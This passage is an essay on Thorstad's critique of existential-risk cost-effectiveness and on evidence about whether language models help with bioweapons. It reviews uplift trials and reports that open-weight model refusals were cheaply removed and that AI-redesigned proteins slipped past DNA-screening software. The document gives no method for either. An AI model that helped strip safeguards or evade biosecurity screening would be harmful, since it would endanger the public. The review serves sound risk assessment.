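All of this assumes that the risk stays constant. Many people who think the risk is high now also believe in a "time of perils", the view that existential risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Ord, for example, puts the risk over all future time at about one in two, only three times his figure for this century.

Vasco Grilo showed how much the result changes if total risk is 10% a century for three centuries and then practically zero. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1000%. Cutting biorisk this century from 1% to 0.99% lowers that chance to 27.0919%. This is a fall of 0.0081 percentage points, compared with 0.01 points for this century alone, so about four-fifths of the benefit lasts. With that pattern of risk, Model 3 would cost roughly $22 to $62 per life-year, almost the same as in 2017.

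Thorstad had already identified this as the best reply to his argument. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he calculated the value of reducing risk when humanity faces a high risk for N centuries and a low one from then on. That value depends mostly on the length of the safe period multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries to reach it, (1 − r)^(N−1), where r is the risk in each dangerous century. The journal version, *High risk, low reward*, compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces it for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, while the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

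Applied to Model 3, with a risk of 20% per century during the perils, his formula gives these costs per life-year:

| Length of the perils | Later risk 1 in 10,000 per century | Later risk 1 in 1,000 per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | $22 to $62 | $220 to $620 |
| 5 centuries | $44 to $120 | $430 to $1,200 |
| 10 centuries | $130 to $370 | $1,300 to $3,600 |
| 20 centuries | $1,200 to $3,400 | $9,200 to $26,000 |
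| 50 centuries | $34,000 to $97,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

The danger has to fall by a factor of a thousand or more within a few centuries.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reason to expect this. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. Even if the nations united and began to care about everyone's survival, he estimates that survival would become at most twenty times more important to them, because several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. That is far less than the argument needs.

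Thorstad has a higher opinion of an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the pessimists mainly fear new technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, which they have little incentive to do when most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

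Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord and other pessimists attribute little of the risk to natural causes. The distance between planets might be a good defence against disease. Even so, the correction depends on total risk, and humanity could still go extinct from other causes if it were safe from every pandemic.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might bring other existential risks under control, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap, because some of his critics rely on that possibility.

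### How many people will there be?

Thorstad's third complaint is that longtermists count the people Earth could support when they should count those likely to be born. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most developed countries. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that no more than 20 to 30 billion people will be born in the future if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. At a hundred years each, 30 billion lives are 3×10¹² life-years. With that figure for L, the cost under Model 3 is about $60,000 to $170,000 per life-year even with no background risk, and assuming a time of perils does not lower it.

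Birth rates two thousand years from now are hard to predict, and Thorstad encourages readers to be uncertain about them. But he is right that a constant population of ten billion for a million years is a strong assumption, and the 2017 paper presents it as a simple starting point.

### Is a small chance enough?

In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, David Mathers (2025) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for an answer to these arguments. The usual answer is that a long, safe future doesn't have to be likely for preventing extinction to be very valuable. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Together these divide the value of preventing extinction by a hundred, which the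 blogger thinks hardly matters when the future might hold 10⁵² people.

The strength of this reply depends on how large a future it assumes. If there is a 1% chance of a perfectly safe future of the size the 2017 paper assumed, and otherwise a constant risk of 20%, a life-year costs about $1,700 to $4,800 under Model 3, still far above the charity benchmark. The chance of safety would have to be between 18% and 50% to bring the cost down to $100. But if the safe future is a billion people for a billion years, an estimate that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls conservative, a 1% chance is enough to bring the cost back to the original $18 to $50.

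Grilo used an estimate of 10²⁸ future lives, far more than Earth could ever hold, and put the chance of a time of perils at one in a trillion. Assuming a biorisk of 1%, he calculated that biosecurity would still save four lives per dollar, thousands of times more than GiveWell's best charities. He added that if the risk were one in a million, biosecurity and those charities would save about the same number of lives per dollar.

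Thorstad answered this kind of argument in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He writes that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols. Most such scenarios must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. The time of perils combines strong claims that risk is very high now, that it will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give the combination a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵. Each time longtermists fall back on a small probability, they give up some orders of magnitude of expected value, so they can't do it indefinitely.

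The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works. In his 2022 abstract, Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and then draws conclusions about the value of reducing risk. Chappell is right that a hypothesis that is probably false can still account for most of the expected value. Thorstad responded that he leaves probabilities to his readers, who already know that uncertainty matters. Chappell also objected that Thorstad treats his own sense of what is implausible as the default and expects everyone else to argue against it.

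Mathers, commenting on the Reflective Altruism post, gave the best reason for taking the time of perils more seriously than the carols. People generally don't want humanity to die out, and they may feel that way for millions of years, so they have a lasting motive to make the future safe. Nobody has a comparable motive to bring about the carols. This supports a non-negligible chance that risk will fall. It gives much less support to the estimate of 10²⁸ people, and the results of the most extreme calculations come mostly from the number of people.

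A funder who doesn't want to rely on such numbers can consider how many deaths the same $250 billion would prevent in ordinary pandemics, which the 2017 cost table leaves out. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people. If one pandemic that deadly occurs this century and the programme prevents a fifth of the deaths, it saves 10 million lives. At the 50 life-years per death that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use elsewhere, that costs $500 per life-year. GiveWell's best charities would still be cheaper, but the programme would gain at least seventy times as many life-years from reducing ordinary pandemic deaths as from preventing extinction in Thorstad's corrected Model 3 with a 20% total risk.

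## Whether AI gives substantial help to bioweapons development

Much recent concern about bioweapons involves large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models could strengthen Ord's argument from the spread of technology by answering expert questions for anyone. Thorstad replied to claims about them in Parts 15 and 16 of "Exaggerating the risks" and drew lessons from the whole discussion of biology in Part 17. *Blog update* (Thorstad 2024) lists all three among that year's posts, so he wrote them before the largest experiments on the question.

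People on both sides tend to run together three claims:

1. AI raises people's scores on tests of biological knowledge and planning.
2. AI makes a deadly biological attack more likely.
3. AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

In his series, Thorstad clearly disputes claims about existential catastrophe, but he doesn't deny that pandemics are a serious danger. He told Pierson and Gibert that effective altruists were among the few groups warning about pandemics before COVID-19, and that they are right that preventing them is important. He objects when they justify this work by appealing to the whole future of humanity rather than to the million or ten million deaths it might prevent.

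In November 2023 a reader called sphor mentioned Thorstad's posts on biology in a comment on the forum article *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*. Another commenter replied that those posts were mostly about existential risk. They added that AI might make bioterrorism easier, and a bad pandemic might then kill many people even if the existential risk stayed tiny. The commenter suspected that Thorstad was also sceptical about ordinary bioterrorism.

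### What AI would have to add

Sandbrink (2023) gave an early and strong version of the worry in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, writing that GPT-4 could already supply information that might have made past weapons programmes succeed. He expected language models to lower the barriers for less skilled people, and biological design tools (AI systems trained on biological data) to extend what sophisticated groups can do.

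The LessWrong post *Propaganda or Science* objected to the evidence behind such warnings. It proposed a principle of substitution, under which a model adds to the danger only if it supplies something people couldn't readily get elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a textbook. One of the experiments it criticised had no control group, so nobody could tell how well the participants would have done without the model. The post also complained that almost all the papers it considered bad had funding from Open Philanthropy. The missing control group is the better objection, though a shared funder is a reason to check the work carefully.

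A co-author of one of the criticised papers accepted some of these points about method, but warned against concluding from the models of the day that later ones would carry no risk. Another reader thought the principle of substitution was too strict because small inconveniences put people off, so a model can make matters worse even if a determined person could find the same information in a library. For this reason, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they already have. A trial with an internet-only control group captures the effort saved as well as any new information.

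Sceptics also question whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) describes a chain of stages that runs from harmful intent through an idea and a design to making, testing and releasing a working agent. Failure at any stage stops the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five independent stages and an attacker has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,100. If AI makes one stage certain, the chance rises fivefold, to 1 in 625. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 40%, the overall chance rises 32-fold, to about 1 in 100. Modest help at every stage can therefore matter more than complete help with gathering information.

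Past attacks don't clearly show which stage is the obstacle. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people, in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the culprit was a government biodefence scientist, who would have had training and facilities that hardly any terrorist has. One case can't prove much, but it fits the view that practical skill is scarce and that even skilled attackers don't easily cause mass deaths. Many sceptics emphasise tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Others think the hard part is the research and testing that a new threat would need.

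If the main obstacle to a biological attack is a lack of motive, better advice from AI adds little risk. But Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries that many people might want to kill millions and that one of them will eventually do it if it becomes easy, according to remarks quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Transformer points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, which is partly why informed people still disagree.

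### The first controlled studies

Two studies in early 2024 included the control groups that earlier studies lacked. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, asked 36 people, some experts and some novices, to plan a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. None of the plans seemed likely to work. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. But the participants used the public versions, which often refused to help, so the results partly reflect those refusals.

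OpenAI avoided that problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training, and compared those who had the model with others who had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. Students with the model scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. OpenAI did not find these differences statistically significant.

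*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, took the change in expert opinion that year as a warning against premature regulation. ITIF recalled that a year earlier experts had said chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". Those experts had plainly spoken too soon, but a small study can miss a real effect. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the differences in OpenAI's study might have been significant with many more participants. He also found that OpenAI's scoring gave no credit for correct later steps to anyone who had missed an early one, so the scores could hide part of what the model had contributed.

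In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that language models and biological design tools posed no immediate risk. They described the existing studies as nascent, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency. Their conclusion was reasonable for the models then available, but it was based on weak evidence and so gave little reassurance about the next generation of models.

### Higher scores

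The test results changed quickly in 2025. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) consists of difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The best model answered roughly 45% correctly, while expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities. This result was harder to dismiss than a good score on textbook facts, because the questions were meant to cover troubleshooting that people usually learn in the lab.

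Models also began to help people write better plans. Early in 2025, Anthropic found a mild benefit for novices, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. A few months later, it found that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. The company then released the model under stricter safeguards, including measures to stop it from helping with weapons. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give such help to people with a basic scientific education.

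Failing to rule something out is weaker than having evidence that it is true. A plan that scores 2.5 times as high can still fail, since one serious mistake may be enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has questioned whether companies' tests measure the risk that someone will develop a weapon, rather than the knowledge that person might use.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues found an even larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but did worse than the models alone. They evidently failed to use some of the models' knowledge because they asked poor questions or did not recognise good answers,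 even though the tasks involved no laboratory work.

By 2026 there was little doubt that AI raises scores. A sceptic who relied on the null results of 2024 would have to drop that part of the argument.

### In the laboratory

The best test of whether better answers lead to better laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices tasks representing the practical work of a virology project, and let only some of them use language models. Hardly anyone in either group completed all the core tasks. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could also have made success less likely. People with models did tend to get further through the steps of a task.

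Romero-Severson and colleagues had run a smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), in which ten novices attempted a standard piece of genetic engineering. The researchers also saw some benefit from AI, but ten people are far too few to establish that it was real. In both trials, wrong answers from the models sometimes delayed the novices, who often lacked the skill to notice the errors.

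These results support the sceptics' argument about tacit knowledge, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. Novices with AI can outscore experts on computer-based tests and still fail at laboratory work. Specialists can also overestimate how much good instructions help, as the virologists who forecast the trial's results did.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite people who carried out complex technical work without formal training, including a Norwegian terrorist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. They also say that models can put into words the elements that a weapons project needs, and they want tests built around those elements. Their examples show that a lack of formal training doesn't always stop someone, but explosives,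 unlike biological agents, don't have to be kept alive. The randomised trial is more relevant, and it found that text alone was usually not enough.

Still, the trial doesn't show that tacit knowledge will remain a barrier. Its participants had one summer, but a determined attacker could practise for years. Anthropic argues that cheaper supplies and easier access to standard equipment have made materials less of an obstacle. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, and a later one may be better at spotting a beginner's mistakes. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its models could improve an established laboratory procedure, not just recite it. The evidence on troubleshooting is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute found that models had outperformed people with doctorates, but on a different test OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% against an expert baseline of 54%.

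### People who already have training

Novices may be the wrong people to study. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, argues that people with some training gain more from AI than beginners do, because they can ask better questions, spot false answers and carry out the advice. OpenAI's 2024 study offers some support for this, since its experts gained more than its students on both measures. Anthropic later reported that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 such biologists, those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and those without it scored 0.37. The graders found flaws in even the best plans and judged none of them fully workable.

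Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has long warned about engineered pandemics, asked graduate-trained biologists to assess an unfamiliar kind of threat. Those with language models did slightly worse than those without, because false statements from the models misled them. The difference was not significant, and specialists in the subject might have caught the errors. As of spring 2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial that compared trained people with and without AI. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because trained people are likely to reach a dangerous level of ability first.

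If Moulange is right, though, AI fits Ord's argument from spreading technology less well than it seems to, because help that is useful mainly to trained biologists doesn't give dangerous abilities to nearly as many people. The danger would come more from existing experts and states, and the question would be how much AI can add to what a capable team can already do.

Biological design tools matter most here, and Moulange gave 80,000 Hours an example that deeply worried him. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check requests for dangerous sequences. Researchers used AI to redesign harmful proteins, and the software missed some of the new versions. Moulange said that the researchers were fairly sure the redesigned proteins would still work, but that it would be unethical to make them and find out. The study shows that AI can weaken one safeguard, but not that anyone can design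 a disease that spreads around the world, which is far harder.

Safeguards in the models themselves also have limits. A company that runs a model on its own computers can make it refuse dangerous requests. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and Gopal and colleagues showed in 2023 that such refusals could be removed easily and cheaply. So the precautions at Anthropic or OpenAI protect the public only while freely available models remain much less capable than theirs.

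### From a deadly attack to an existential one

None of these trials measures the chance of an attack. The best available estimates come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, for which Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. Luca Righetti also worked on the randomised laboratory trial. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities. One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which models had already done by the time the survey came out.

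A constant annual risk of 1.5% gives about a two in three chance of at least one such epidemic over 75 years, compared with one in five at the baseline rate. The experts also thought that safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders could together bring the annual risk back down to about 0.4%. These are opinions about events with almost no precedent, and the experts gave them before they could see the result of the laboratory trial. Even so, a policymaker who gave them only partial weight would have good reason to pay for protection.

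The survey gives much less support to Ord's figure. At 1.5% a year, there would be one and a half such epidemics per century on average. To produce Ord's 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe, about one in 45 of them would have to cause such a catastrophe. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about 0.001% of humanity. If 1 in 10,000 of these epidemics caused an existential catastrophe, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for pandemics from laboratories, the risk would be about 1 in 6,700 per century, more than 200 times smaller than Ord's.

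AI could raise that conditional probability too, if design tools let an attacker make something far worse than nature has produced. The uplift trials test only whether people can do known things more easily with AI, so a person could accept every positive result and still share Thorstad's doubts about extinction. To change his mind, someone would need to show that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and by enough to threaten humanity as a whole.
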